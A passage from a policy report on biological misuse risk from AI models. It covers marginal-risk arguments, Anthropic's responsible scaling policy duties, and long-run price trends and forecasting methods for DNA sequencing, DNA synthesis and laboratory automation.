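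Williams and colleagues agree that the basic reasoning is intuitive. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model may not make the world much safer, and they take time and money. But to act on this reasoning, a company would have to establish that the other model is as capable as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. The company may overestimate the other model's abilities if public claims exaggerate them, and underestimate its safeguards if the competitor keeps some of them secret. Either error would make the company more willing to weaken its own protections.

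Even with perfect information, the total risk from misuse would stay the same only under certain conditions:

- Attackers would have to know about the less protected model. Williams and colleagues consider this questionable, because information about its dangerous abilities may not be public.
- Attackers would have to be able to switch to it easily. This is also questionable, particularly if the other model is an open one that they would have to run themselves.
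- Attackers would have to gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because different models can have complementary strengths.

An attacker might use a well-known model instead of a more capable but obscure one. If the company behind the well-known model relaxed its safeguards, that attacker would be more likely to succeed, even though a more dangerous model was already available.

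Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could erode. A single company could abandon its safeguards and trigger a rapid race to the bottom, or many companies could make small reductions that each look reasonable and go unnoticed. Cheaper laboratory work could make the small reductions harder to notice, because nobody would know how much of the rise in risk came from AI companies' decisions.

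Other industries offer a little support for comparisons of this kind. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may judge that one more adds fairly little risk. But unlike AI developers, those laboratories are under strict oversight. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

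They also question whether a small marginal contribution excuses a company. In their example, a worker becomes ill after working at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mining company could truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its negligence, but some courts would still hold all five liable. By the same logic, a company whose model was one of several that could have helped an attacker might not escape responsibility by pointing to the others.

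### Anthropic's duties when it relies on marginal risk

Anthropic's position on competitors has changed several times. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from a high level of future safeguards, which it might reduce if competitors did less, and that it now starts from a lower level and promises more if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

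For known chemical and biological weapons, this change makes little immediate difference, because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections whatever other companies do. The change matters more for novel weapons, because Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards that can withstand well-resourced attackers but doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

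The policy does, however, place extra duties on Anthropic when it uses this kind of argument. They apply if the company determines that AI systems such as its own are imposing a high absolute level of risk across the industry, and if it justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution. Its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, must then cover:

- how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
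- how far these comparisons influenced the risk assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' models.

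These duties address part of the problem that Alaga and Chen describe, since Anthropic has to discuss the total risk as well as the risk it adds. But they set no limit on the total. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic reports that risk is unacceptably high but justifies deployment anyway, the report won't provoke the same reaction as a pause would. They also note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. On balance, they came to see the new policy more favourably than they did at first. If Anthropic had kept both its promise to pause and the old exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

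The duties also cover only one source of a rising baseline, other AI systems. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it argued instead that cheap laboratory services had made its model's help less important, it would be reasoning the same way, but it wouldn't have to make the extra disclosures or get the board's approval.

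## What has happened to the prices of sequencing, synthesis and laboratory automation

To keep its thresholds up to date, a developer has to know how much cheaper laboratory work has become, which varies a lot by type of work. DNA sequencing became almost a million times cheaper per base between 2001 and 2022, with the steepest fall occurring over about four years. The price of DNA synthesis has fallen more slowly, especially for short strands. Nobody seems to have published a long-term price record for laboratory automation.

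The main sequencing figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked spending at the sequencing centres it funded. The main synthesis figures come from Rob Carlson, who began surveying the biotechnology industry in 2000 as a research fellow in Berkeley.

| Record | Collected by | What it measures | Years | Total fall | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
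| Sequencing | NHGRI | Cost to large research centres, per million bases | 2001–2022 | About 880,000-fold | 48% |
| Short synthetic strands | Carlson | Price to buyers, per base | 1995–2017 | 15-fold | 12% |
| Assembled genes | Carlson | Price to buyers, per base | 1999–2017 | 1,250-fold | 33% |
| Laboratory automation | Nobody | – | – | – | – |

None of these declines was steady, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular year.

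### Sequencing from 2001 to 2022

NHGRI's basic unit is the cost of producing a million bases, or letters, of DNA sequence. The figure includes labour, chemicals, administration and overheads, plus the sequencing machines, whose cost NHGRI spreads over three years. It leaves out quality control, the development of better methods and most of the analysis that follows. Kris Wetterstrand, who runs the tracking, and Jonathan LoTempio print the full record in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. It falls into periods with very different rates of decline:

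| Period | Cost per million bases | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $5,292 to $397 | 35% a year |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $397 to $0.09 | 86% a year |
| January 2012 to April 2015 | $0.09 to $0.05 | 17% a year |
| April to July 2015 | $0.05 to $0.015 | About 70% in one quarter |
| July 2015 to November 2018 | $0.015 to $0.015 | None |
| November 2018 to May 2019 | $0.015 to $0.007 | About half in six months |
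| May 2019 to May 2022 | $0.007 to $0.006 | About 5% a year |

The cost fell about 59,000-fold in the ten years and four months before January 2012, the midpoint of the record, and about 15-fold in the same length of time after it. Most of the later fall came in two short drops, with long flat stretches around them. The figures aren't adjusted for inflation, but adjusting them would make little difference to changes of this size.

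Sequencing costs collapsed after 2007 because the technology changed. The record covers machines that used the older Sanger method up to October 2007, and "second-generation" machines, which produce far more data from much shorter pieces of DNA, from January 2008. The cost per million bases fell from $397 to $15 in six months. The record probably makes the change look more sudden than it was, because NHGRI often gathered data on new machines before the centres put them into routine use, and it added the second-generation machines to the curve only in 2008.

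The drop in 2015 came instead from the centres' adoption of the HiSeq X Ten, a system from the American company Illumina. The system's chemistry was largely unchanged. The savings came from running many instruments in parallel, so they mainly benefited laboratories with a great deal of DNA to sequence.

People usually quote the cost of a whole human genome instead, which NHGRI calculates from the same data. It multiplies the cost per million bases by 3,000, the approximate size of the genome in millions of bases, and then by the coverage, meaning the number of times the machines read each base on average. In October 2005, for example, the calculation was

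$$\$767 \times 3{,}000 \times 6 \approx \$13.8 \text{ million}.$$

NHGRI assumes a coverage of 6 for Sanger machines and 30 for Illumina's, because Illumina's shorter pieces are harder to put together and need more overlap. The cost per genome therefore fell less than the cost per million bases. Between October 2007 and January 2012, the cost per million bases fell about 4,400-fold and the cost per genome about 930-fold. The second figure is closer to the change in cost for a researcher sequencing a genome.

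Even that figure is an estimate, not an amount anyone paid. In 2005 the centres were mostly working on other species. The dog genome, which is similar in size to the human one, cost about $30 million over the life of the project, roughly twice the October 2005 estimate for a human genome, though the project included earlier years when sequencing was more expensive. The later estimates apply only when a finished reference genome exists to guide the work, so they don't give the cost of sequencing an unfamiliar organism from scratch.

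After 2015, the values in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's per-genome table lag three reports behind the per-million-base values they should be calculated from, so the per-million-base table is safer for dating a change. The roughly $3 billion cost of the Human Genome Project, which popular accounts often use as the starting point, also covered technology development, mapping and the genomes of other species. The working draft of the human genome cost about $300 million, and NHGRI estimated the cost per genome in September 2001 at $95 million. Starting from $3 billion therefore exaggerates the fall by a factor of ten to thirty.

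The record also comes from a small and unusual group of laboratories. NHGRI funded as many as twelve sequencing centres in 2000 but only three between 2008 and 2015, all working at a scale few others could match. The last few data points are based on very little sequencing. Between February and May 2022, the centres reported about 2 million megabases of new sequence, enough for about 23 human genomes at 30-fold coverage. In one quarter around the start of 2020, they produced enough for about 17,000.

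The public record of sequencing costs stops in 2022. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023), a widely used copy of the series, had no later figures when its publisher archived the page in November 2026. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace the series. NHGRI now spreads its projects over many research groups, so it no longer needs the figures to manage a few large centres, and different machines now produce different kinds of data. For example, machines that read long stretches of DNA cost more per base but make it easier to assemble a new genome.

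### Sequencing since 2022

The more recent figures come mostly from companies that sell the machines. Illumina's newest system cut the cost to $200 per genome, according to Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update*. Ultima Genomics, a newer competitor, claimed $100 in 2022 and $80 in 2025. Labiotech's *The past, present, and future of genome sequencing* reports that the Chinese company MGI claims less than $100 at large scale.

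These claims leave out costs that NHGRI counted. Science's *A $100 genome?* (2022) pointed out that Ultima's $100 covered only the chemicals, not labour, the machine, or the work before and after sequencing. NHGRI's last figures imply a cost of about $550 per genome. Comparing that with Ultima's $80 would suggest a fall of 85% in three years, but if Ultima calculated the $80 in the same way as the $100, some of the fall comes from counting fewer costs.

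The price of the sequencer alone can greatly change the cost per genome. Element Biosciences announced a $100 genome on a sequencer that costs $689,000, according to SanDiegOmics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform*. Spread over three years, as NHGRI would do it, the machine costs about $230,000 a year. A laboratory that sequenced 10,000 genomes a year would pay $23 per genome for the machine, while one that sequenced 1,000 would pay $230, more than twice the advertised price.

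Laboratories' own costs and prices are a useful check on these figures. The Sanger Institute, a large British genome centre, could sequence a human genome for around $500 by 2022, close to NHGRI's figure. In an undated notice, the UW Biotechnology Center's *Bio-Tech update* offers a block of sequencing on one of Illumina's newest machines for $2,050, including consulting and support. The block provides enough data for about four human genomes at 30-fold coverage, or roughly $490 each, which is more than twice Illumina's headline figure.

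The products differ in quality too. Illumina (2025) complained that Ultima tests its accuracy on a subset of the standard benchmark that excludes 4.2% of the genome, and reported many more errors on the whole benchmark. Illumina has an interest in criticizing Ultima, but its complaint shows that "genomes" from different companies aren't necessarily equivalent.

In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), posted on his site synthesis.cc, Carlson also bases his latest sequencing figures on a new machine, Ultima's UG 100. It can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year at 30x coverage, and starting a run takes someone about an hour. In February 2026 Ultima announced a model that can sequence 60,000 a year, according to Front Line Genomics. The technology is still improving, and sequencing is probably cheaper than it was in 2022, but no public source measures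 any drop using NHGRI's definition of cost.

### Synthesis of short strands and whole genes

DNA synthesis has two price records because customers buy two main products, oligonucleotides and genes. Oligonucleotides, or "oligos", are short strands, usually some tens of bases long, that manufacturers build chemically, one base at a time. Genes are much longer, and manufacturers make them by joining many oligos, so the price of a gene includes assembly as well as the raw DNA.

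Carlson collected the early prices by telephoning people in the industry and searching journal articles and technical notes. Later figures come from price surveys and interviews. His table gives one price per product for each year he could cover:

| Product | Period | Price per base | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short strands | 1995 to 2006 | $0.75 to $0.10 | 17% |
| Short strands | 2006 to 2017 | $0.10 to $0.05 | 6% |
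| Assembled genes | 1999 to 2007 | $25 to $0.50 | 39% |
| Assembled genes | 2007 to 2014 | $0.50 to $0.15 | 16% |
| Assembled genes | 2014 to 2017 | $0.15 to $0.02 | 49% |

These rates are rougher than NHGRI's. Carlson gives no range of prices or number of sellers, and he rounds so heavily that the only change he recorded for short strands after 2012, from $0.06 to $0.05, is a drop of 17%. He acknowledges the data's limits. His table also has a sequencing column, but it drops a thousandfold between 2014 and 2015, when NHGRI's costs fell by about two thirds. Carlson recommends using NHGRI's figures for sequencing.

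Short DNA strands stopped getting much cheaper because the DNA itself had become a small part of manufacturers' costs. Carlson (2014), in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves*, explained that manufacturers spent more on rent, insurance and labour than on materials, and that even the shipping tubes and other supplies cost more than the DNA. For strands of up to about 50 bases, length made little difference to production costs. He expected prices to fall little further unless someone replaced the human labour or the chemistry that the industry had long relied on.

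Synthetic genes continued to get cheaper, partly because some companies were selling a less finished product. By 2014 some sold gene fragments for as little as $0.15 per base, but the customer then had to join the fragments and put them into an organism. The time and labour this took offset some of the apparent saving.

By 2016, in Carlson's table, a base in a finished gene cost less than a base in a short strand. This is possible, even though manufacturers make genes from short strands, because the two prices cover different methods. The short-strand price is for strands made the traditional way, in relatively large volumes on columns. Carlson explains in his 2025 update that manufacturers can now assemble genes from far cheaper strands, made in tiny volumes on arrays. He had trouble finding firm data on these strands, and people in the industry claim prices from $0.00001 to $0.001 per base.

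The performance of the machines is even harder to follow. Carlson used to track how many bases one person could synthesise in a day with commercially available equipment, which rose from about 15,000 in 1997 to 2.5 million in 2007. In 2025 he wrote that no new synthesis instruments, and no relevant performance figures, had appeared since 2008. He was sure that productivity had risen substantially on machines that companies build for their own use, but outsiders can't measure it.

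Carlson's remark about performance figures is better supported than his remark about instruments. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, updated in August 2026, lists a benchtop synthesiser at about $200,000, so machines do exist. But Carlson noted in an earlier post that he hadn't worked out the productivity of any newer machines that might be on sale, and nobody has extended his series to cover them. Readers therefore have to infer from prices how synthesis technology has improved since 2008.

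### Recent list prices for synthetic DNA

In March 2025 Elegen, a Californian company that makes long pieces of DNA without using living cells, cut its prices by 25%, to as little as $0.15 per base pair. In January 2026 it announced a new production system and prices as low as $0.07 per base pair. Its product page, *ENFINIA Linear DNA to 7kb for just $0.07/bp*, advertises the DNA as 50% cheaper.

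The fall of about half in less than a year may reflect only a change in one company's cheapest offer, rather than the start of a steep new trend. The $0.07 price applies to linear DNA of up to 7,000 base pairs. Plasmids, which are loops of DNA that researchers commonly put into cells, start at $0.12. Elegen's 2025 release covered both products and gave a single minimum of $0.15. If plasmids also started at $0.15 then, their minimum price has fallen by 20%. Elegen also offers unpublished bulk discounts, so the change for its largest customers may have been bigger or smaller than either figure.

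A market price series would have to follow the same product across many sellers and give more weight to those that sell more. Elegen's announcements cover only one seller, and they are a biased sample because companies issue press releases when they cut prices and tend to stay quiet when they raise them. The product also changes, since part of Elegen's pitch in 2026 was that customers could now buy higher-quality DNA for what they used to pay for cruder fragments. Carlson's surveys at least draw on more than one seller.

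Other prices from around the same time are mostly higher. The Centre for Future Generations puts synthesis in general at €0.10 to €0.30 per base, and gene fragments from a large manufacturer at €0.06 to €0.20. Elegen's cheapest product is therefore near the bottom of the range.

All of these prices are well above the $0.02 that Carlson recorded for genes in 2017, his last figure. The available figures don't establish a reliable trend. Comparing Carlson's $0.02 with Elegen's $0.07 suggests that synthetic genes became more than three times as expensive in nine years, while Elegen's prices alone suggest that the price was halving every year. The seller may have lost money at the 2017 price. That price may also have been for a simpler product or from an unusually cheap seller, and nobody has published the data that would settle this.

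### Why a price is not a cost

A cost is what a producer spends to make something, and a price is what a buyer pays for it, which in a healthy business is a little more. Carlson changed the label on his charts from "cost" to "price" in 2014. The gap between cost and price was too small to matter while some figures were changing by as much as a factor of ten in a year. Once they were changing by a few per cent a year, a company's decision about its profit margin could easily affect the price more than any improvement in its technology.

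Carlson reports that many companies sold synthetic DNA for less than it cost them to make, and that most of the firms that once offered DNA or gene synthesis as a service no longer exist. Some sellers lose money on purpose, either to attract customers to their other services or to keep their factories busy enough to supply their own projects cheaply. Others try only to break even. Prices can therefore vary widely at any one time, even among sellers using similar technology.

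Gene synthesis is a difficult business because customers don't need much DNA. A biotechnology company may order many versions of a gene while testing designs, but once it has the one it wants, a single copy can in principle be enough to make billions of units of the final product. A computer maker that wants a more powerful chip, by contrast, has to pay for more transistors in every chip it sells. Carlson found that the price per base had fallen about as fast as demand had grown, which left the industry's total revenue roughly flat for a decade.

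Carlson expects prices that are below cost to go back up occasionally, when sellers can no longer afford their losses or when bankruptcies leave the survivors with less competition. Customers do pay less while investors cover the losses, but a price drop funded this way is little evidence of whether prices will fall again.

Sequencing had the opposite problem. By 2014 Illumina's machines produced so much of the world's sequence data that, in Carlson's judgement, the company was effectively setting prices for the whole industry. It had little reason to lower them. He blamed the lack of real competition for the flattening of sequencing prices in the preceding years, and expected no substantial fall until a serious competitor threatened Illumina's market share.

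Later events only partly fit this explanation. The large drop in 2015 came from Illumina's own new system, not a competitor's. Carlson knew the system was coming but left Illumina's advertised $1,000 genome off his chart because it applied only to human DNA. The flat prices from 2015 to 2018 fit his account better, as do the cheaper offers that appeared once Ultima, MGI and Element were competing for the same customers.

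NHGRI reports what sequencing costs, but much of a sequencing centre's cost is the price of Illumina's machines and chemicals. From the start of 2013, NHGRI stopped collecting data on the two rival second-generation systems because Illumina's had taken over. The flat stretches after that date could mean that the technology had stopped improving or that Illumina was keeping the savings. NHGRI's data don't show which, but a new competitor would be more likely to bring prices down if Illumina was keeping the savings.

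For people who set thresholds, the price shows more directly than the cost what people outside the industry can afford. The cost helps them judge how long that price can last and how much lower it could go.

### Laboratory automation

Laboratory automation has no price series equivalent to NHGRI's, partly because there has been so little automation to measure. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company that runs automated laboratories, told shareholders in its report for 2025 that scientists around the world still do most biotechnology work by hand, and that the cost of developing drugs rises every year, unlike costs in fields such as solar panels and microprocessors. Ginkgo sells automation, so it has a reason to stress how much manual work remains, but its account makes it seem unlikely that the cost of laboratory work as a whole has fallen nearly as fast as the cost of sequencing.

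The clearest published prices are for "cloud laboratories", where customers order experiments online and robots carry them out. In July 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* listed prices of $39 to $199 per sample for routine work such as making, purifying and measuring a protein. The cheapest services took five to eleven days, and those that used living bacteria took up to three weeks.

These prices are from one company in one month. Ginkgo Bioworks opened the service only in 2026, so there is no earlier list to compare them with. Customers who want anything not on the list get an individual quote. At the launch, Ginkgo introduced an AI agent that reads a description of an experiment, checks whether the company's 70 or more instruments can run it, and gives a price. Outsiders have no way to collect these quotes.

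The listed prices also may not cover Ginkgo's costs. Jason Kelly, the company's chief executive, told a US House committee in March 2024 that Ginkgo had invested more than $1 billion in its platform and that its cost per project falls as it does more projects (Kelly 2024). Ginkgo used up $171 million in cash in 2025, down from $383 million in 2024. A price of $39 per sample could reflect very efficient robots or investors paying for part of each experiment, and the public figures don't show how much each contributes.

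Prices for whole systems are even harder to compare. The US Department of Energy has agreed to pay Ginkgo up to $47 million over four years for an automated laboratory that will have 97 robotic carts and more than 100 instruments by 2030. The contract also covers design and integration, so dividing the total by the number of carts, which gives about $485,000 each, would be a misleading way to price a cart. The next large system will probably have a different mix of equipment, so even a long list of such contracts wouldn't provide prices that could be compared over time.

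OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5, which the company has since replaced with stronger models, to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory. The aim was to make a standard fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible in a mixture extracted from cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds, the cost of producing the protein was 40% below the previous lowest cost. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* attributes the earlier result to Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford and quotes Jewett calling the improvement "a pretty big deal".

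The 40% saving is in the cost of reaction ingredients per gram of protein, as defined in the paper behind the announcement, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. That cost excludes robot time, the laboratory building, and use of the model, so the saving doesn't show that automation became cheaper. It also applies to one protein in one system, and experienced people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures. The result is evidence that a model with access to robots can make laboratory work cheaper by finding cheaper recipes.

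The experiment tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. OpenAI says an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might manage dozens. At that speed, the cost of ingredients becomes the main limit on how much a laboratory can do. Cheaper robots would then save less than one might expect, because most of the remaining cost would be for supplies.

Even throughput is hard to count. A plate in this experiment has 384 wells, so 580 plates have room for more than 220,000 reactions. OpenAI uses 36,000 both for the reactions it ran and for the different mixtures it tested, but these numbers would be the same only if most wells were empty or the laboratory never repeated a test. A comparison with another laboratory would depend heavily on whether that laboratory reported reactions or mixtures.

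Laboratory automation has no long price series mainly because it has no standard unit of work. Sequencing and synthesis can be priced per base of DNA, and even their records have serious gaps. In automation, a "sample" can mean a quick measurement or a week of work, and a robotic system can replace a single repetitive step or most of what a technician does. A company could build an index of its own output per dollar, but the index would shift whenever its customers ordered a different mix of work. An outsider would need the price of the same set of routine tasks, at the same quality, over many years. Ginkgo's list could become the start of such a record if the company keeps offering the same services and someone saves the prices each year.

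## How experience curves turn past prices into forecasts

Forecasters usually extend a price record by linking the fall in cost either to how much of a product people have made so far or to the passing of time. In tests on dozens of technologies, the two methods did about equally well, and their errors grew quickly with the number of years ahead. Both methods are hard to apply to biology, because the price records for DNA meet only some of the conditions for this kind of forecast, and sequencing was the most erratic technology in one large test.

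### Wright's law and the exponential time trend

Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft costs by Theodore Wright. In logarithms, the constant fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production (everything made so far) becomes a straight line:

$$\log(\text{cost}) = \text{constant} + \omega \times \log(\text{cumulative production})$$

The exponent $\omega$ is negative if costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by $2^{\omega}$, so the cost falls by a fraction $1 - 2^{\omega}$, known as the learning rate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated $\omega$ at −0.38 for solar panels, a learning rate of about 23%, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). A panel that cost $100 would cost $77 after one doubling and $59 after two.

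Costs can fall slowly despite a high learning rate if cumulative production takes a long time to double. Lafond and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 69% for isopropyl alcohol and about 44% for transistors. But cumulative production of the alcohol took roughly 30 years to double, while cumulative production of transistors took a little over one. The alcohol's cost therefore fell by only about 4% a year, compared with 39% for transistors.

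The exponential time trend leaves production out:

$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$$

Here $p_0$ is the cost at the start, $p_t$ is the cost $t$ years later, and $\mu$ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. For solar panels, $\mu$ is about −0.12, a fall of roughly 11% a year. Researchers in this field often call the trend "Moore's law", even for products such as beer or aluminium, after Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

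The time trend is easier to use because a forecaster needs only the date. To forecast the cost in 2031 with Wright's law, the forecaster first has to predict how much people will produce by then.

If production grows at a steady rate, the two methods give the same answer. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20%. Costs then fall by 20% every two years, or about 10.6% a year, which is an exponential time trend. In general, if the logarithm of cumulative production grows by $r$ each year, then $\mu = \omega r$. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and it holds closely in real data. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimated $\omega$ at −0.380 and $r$ at 0.318. Their product is −0.121, which matches the $\mu$ they estimated directly from costs.

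Cumulative production tends to grow steadily even when yearly production doesn't, because one good or bad year changes the running total only slightly. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing. If yearly production grows by about 10% a year on average, the growth of cumulative production has about a twentieth of the variance of yearly production growth. A forecaster therefore rarely sees the large swings in experience that would help separate its effect from that of time.

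The two forecasts diverge when the growth rate of production changes permanently. In the example above, suppose cumulative production starts to double every four years instead of every two. Something that costs $100 today would cost about $57 in ten years under Wright's law, but $33 under the old time trend.

If AI models led laboratories to order much more DNA, Wright's law would imply that prices should fall faster, while the time trend would imply that they should keep falling at the same rate. But a good fit to Wright's law doesn't prove that experience lowers costs. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so the causation may run partly the other way.

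### How the forecasts did in tests

A formula can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so researchers test forecasting methods with hindcasts. They pick a past date, forecast using only the data available by then, and compare the forecast with what happened.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, using records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law forecast best, with the time trend close behind. The others were a law based on economies of scale, which uses only the current year's production, and several combinations and variants. One combination, of Wright's law with a time trend, fitted the past well, but its errors were so large and inconsistent that they dropped it from the comparison.

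The errors varied about ten times more from one technology to another than from one law to another. A developer forecasting the price of DNA synthesis would therefore learn more from finding out how predictable that price has been than from choosing the best law.

Nagy and colleagues had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time and assumed that costs would return to it. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) instead started each forecast from the latest cost and applied the average recent rate of change. This is a random walk with drift, in which a surprise permanently shifts the path of future costs. For example, after new machines made DNA sequencing much cheaper in 2008, a forecaster using the fitted line would have expected costs to rise back towards it, while one using the random walk would have started from the new, lower cost.

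Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short periods. They collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They based each forecast on six years of data, which gave five yearly changes in cost. They could make 8,212 forecasts this way, and they used the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead. When they repeated the test with longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the errors shrank. That suggests the underlying rates of decline were fairly stable for most of these technologies, since older data would otherwise have made the forecasts worse.

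Lafond and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on Wright's law for 51 products and technologies, again basing each forecast on five yearly changes. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the time trend, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did somewhat better at the longest horizons, but few records were long enough to test those.

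Even this slight advantage probably overstates how useful Wright's law is in practice, because Lafond and colleagues used the actual figures for later production. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and errors in that prediction would add to the errors in the cost forecast. Wright's law is more useful for conditional questions, such as how costs would change if a government doubled its purchases, provided that higher production actually lowers costs.

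The three tests aren't independent confirmations of one another, because J. Doyne Farmer worked on all of them and they drew mostly on one database. Lafond and colleagues note that an earlier study by Stephan Alberth found experience curves far better than a time trend. They also warn that their sample is probably strongly biased, because the records come from published experience curves, and people tend to publish curves for products whose costs fell.

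Farmer and Lafond kept only the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record, so their selection used information that a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. The 13 technologies they left out included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting the price of a young technology can't know which group it will end up in.

Expert judgement isn't obviously better. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes a 2021 comparison of experts with both formulas on six energy technologies. Costs tended to fall faster than either the experts or the formulas predicted. Farmer and Lafond found a slight tendency for technologies to improve more slowly than forecast, but only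 at horizons longer than 11 years. Forecasters therefore can't correct these errors by always adjusting their forecasts in the same direction.

### How quickly the errors grow

A price forecast is of little use for setting a threshold unless it comes with a range. Farmer and Lafond give a formula for that range. The error in a time-trend forecast comes from future surprises and from a mistaken estimate of the yearly trend.

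Let $K$ be the yearly volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost. Let $\tau$ be the number of years ahead and $m$ the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. If the surprises are independent, their variances add up to $K^2\tau$ over $\tau$ years. The estimated trend is an average of $m$ yearly changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$. A mistake in the trend repeats every year, which multiplies the mistake by $\tau$ and its variance by $\tau^2$. The total variance of the forecast error is therefore

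$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

If $K = 0.2$ and $m = 5$, which are illustrative values and don't describe an actual technology, the variance at five years is $0.04 \times (5 + 5) = 0.4$. One standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.63. Because this is a natural logarithm, it corresponds to a factor of $e^{0.63}$, or about 1.9. At ten years the variance is $0.04 \times (10 + 20) = 1.2$, and one standard deviation is a factor of about 3.0. If the forecast for year ten were $10, one standard deviation either way would give a range of about $3.30 to $30. The true cost would fall outside that range about a third of the time.

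The trend term exceeds the surprise term once the forecast covers a longer period than the record. In the ten-year example, it accounts for two thirds of the variance. A longer record shrinks the trend term, so with 15 yearly changes instead of five, the factor at ten years falls from 3.0 to about 2.3. Even someone who knew the trend exactly would face a factor of 1.9, because the surprises would remain.

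The basic formula also understates forecast errors for short records, for two reasons. First, a forecaster has to estimate $K$ from the same few data points as the trend, which multiplies the expected squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, or 2 when $m$ is 5. Second, surprises tend to come in runs, so a year when costs fall unusually fast is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond found that ignoring this made the predicted squared errors too small by about another factor of two. Together, these corrections roughly double the typical error in logarithms, so the factors of 1.9 and 3.0 would become about 3.5 and 9.

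A forecast can still be informative when a technology has a long and fairly smooth price record. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices, which fell by about 10% a year on average, with a volatility of 0.15. They forecast that prices would probably keep falling at about the same rate, but gave a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### DNA sequencing in the tests

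For DNA sequencing, Farmer and Lafond used 13 yearly figures from NHGRI for the cost per human-sized genome, starting in 2001, and adjusted them for inflation. Sequencing had the fastest average fall in cost and the largest volatility of all the technologies in their study. The table compares it with some of the others. The last column gives $e^K$, the factor by which costs would typically differ from the trend in a single year.

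| Technology | Average fall per year | Volatility ($K$) | Typical one-year surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | Factor of 2.3 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | Factor of 1.4 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | Factor of 1.3 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | Factor of 1.5 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | Factor of 1.2 |
| Polystyrene | 6% | 0.09 | Factor of 1.1 |

Technologies whose costs fell faster also tended to have more volatile costs, and sequencing is an extreme case. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance, but suggested that it might reflect a trade-off between risk and return in technological investment, or that faster improvement might amplify fluctuations. The pattern makes thresholds harder to set, because the inputs whose prices fall fastest also tend to be the ones whose prices are hardest to forecast.

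The test as a whole is weak evidence that the method works for sequencing. Under Farmer and Lafond's procedure, a 13-year record yields only 28 of the more than 8,000 forecasts, and many of those overlap. Nearly three quarters of the 53 technologies were chemicals and metals, whose costs mostly fell by less than 12% a year. The method could therefore fail badly on sequencing without visibly changing the pooled results.

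The tests of Wright's law almost certainly didn't include sequencing. Lafond and colleagues started with the same 53 technologies but removed sequencing, because they had no production data for it, and electric cookers, because production of those hadn't grown. Nagy and colleagues accepted only technologies with at least ten years of production data, so sequencing is very unlikely to have been among their 62.

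### The debate in 2026

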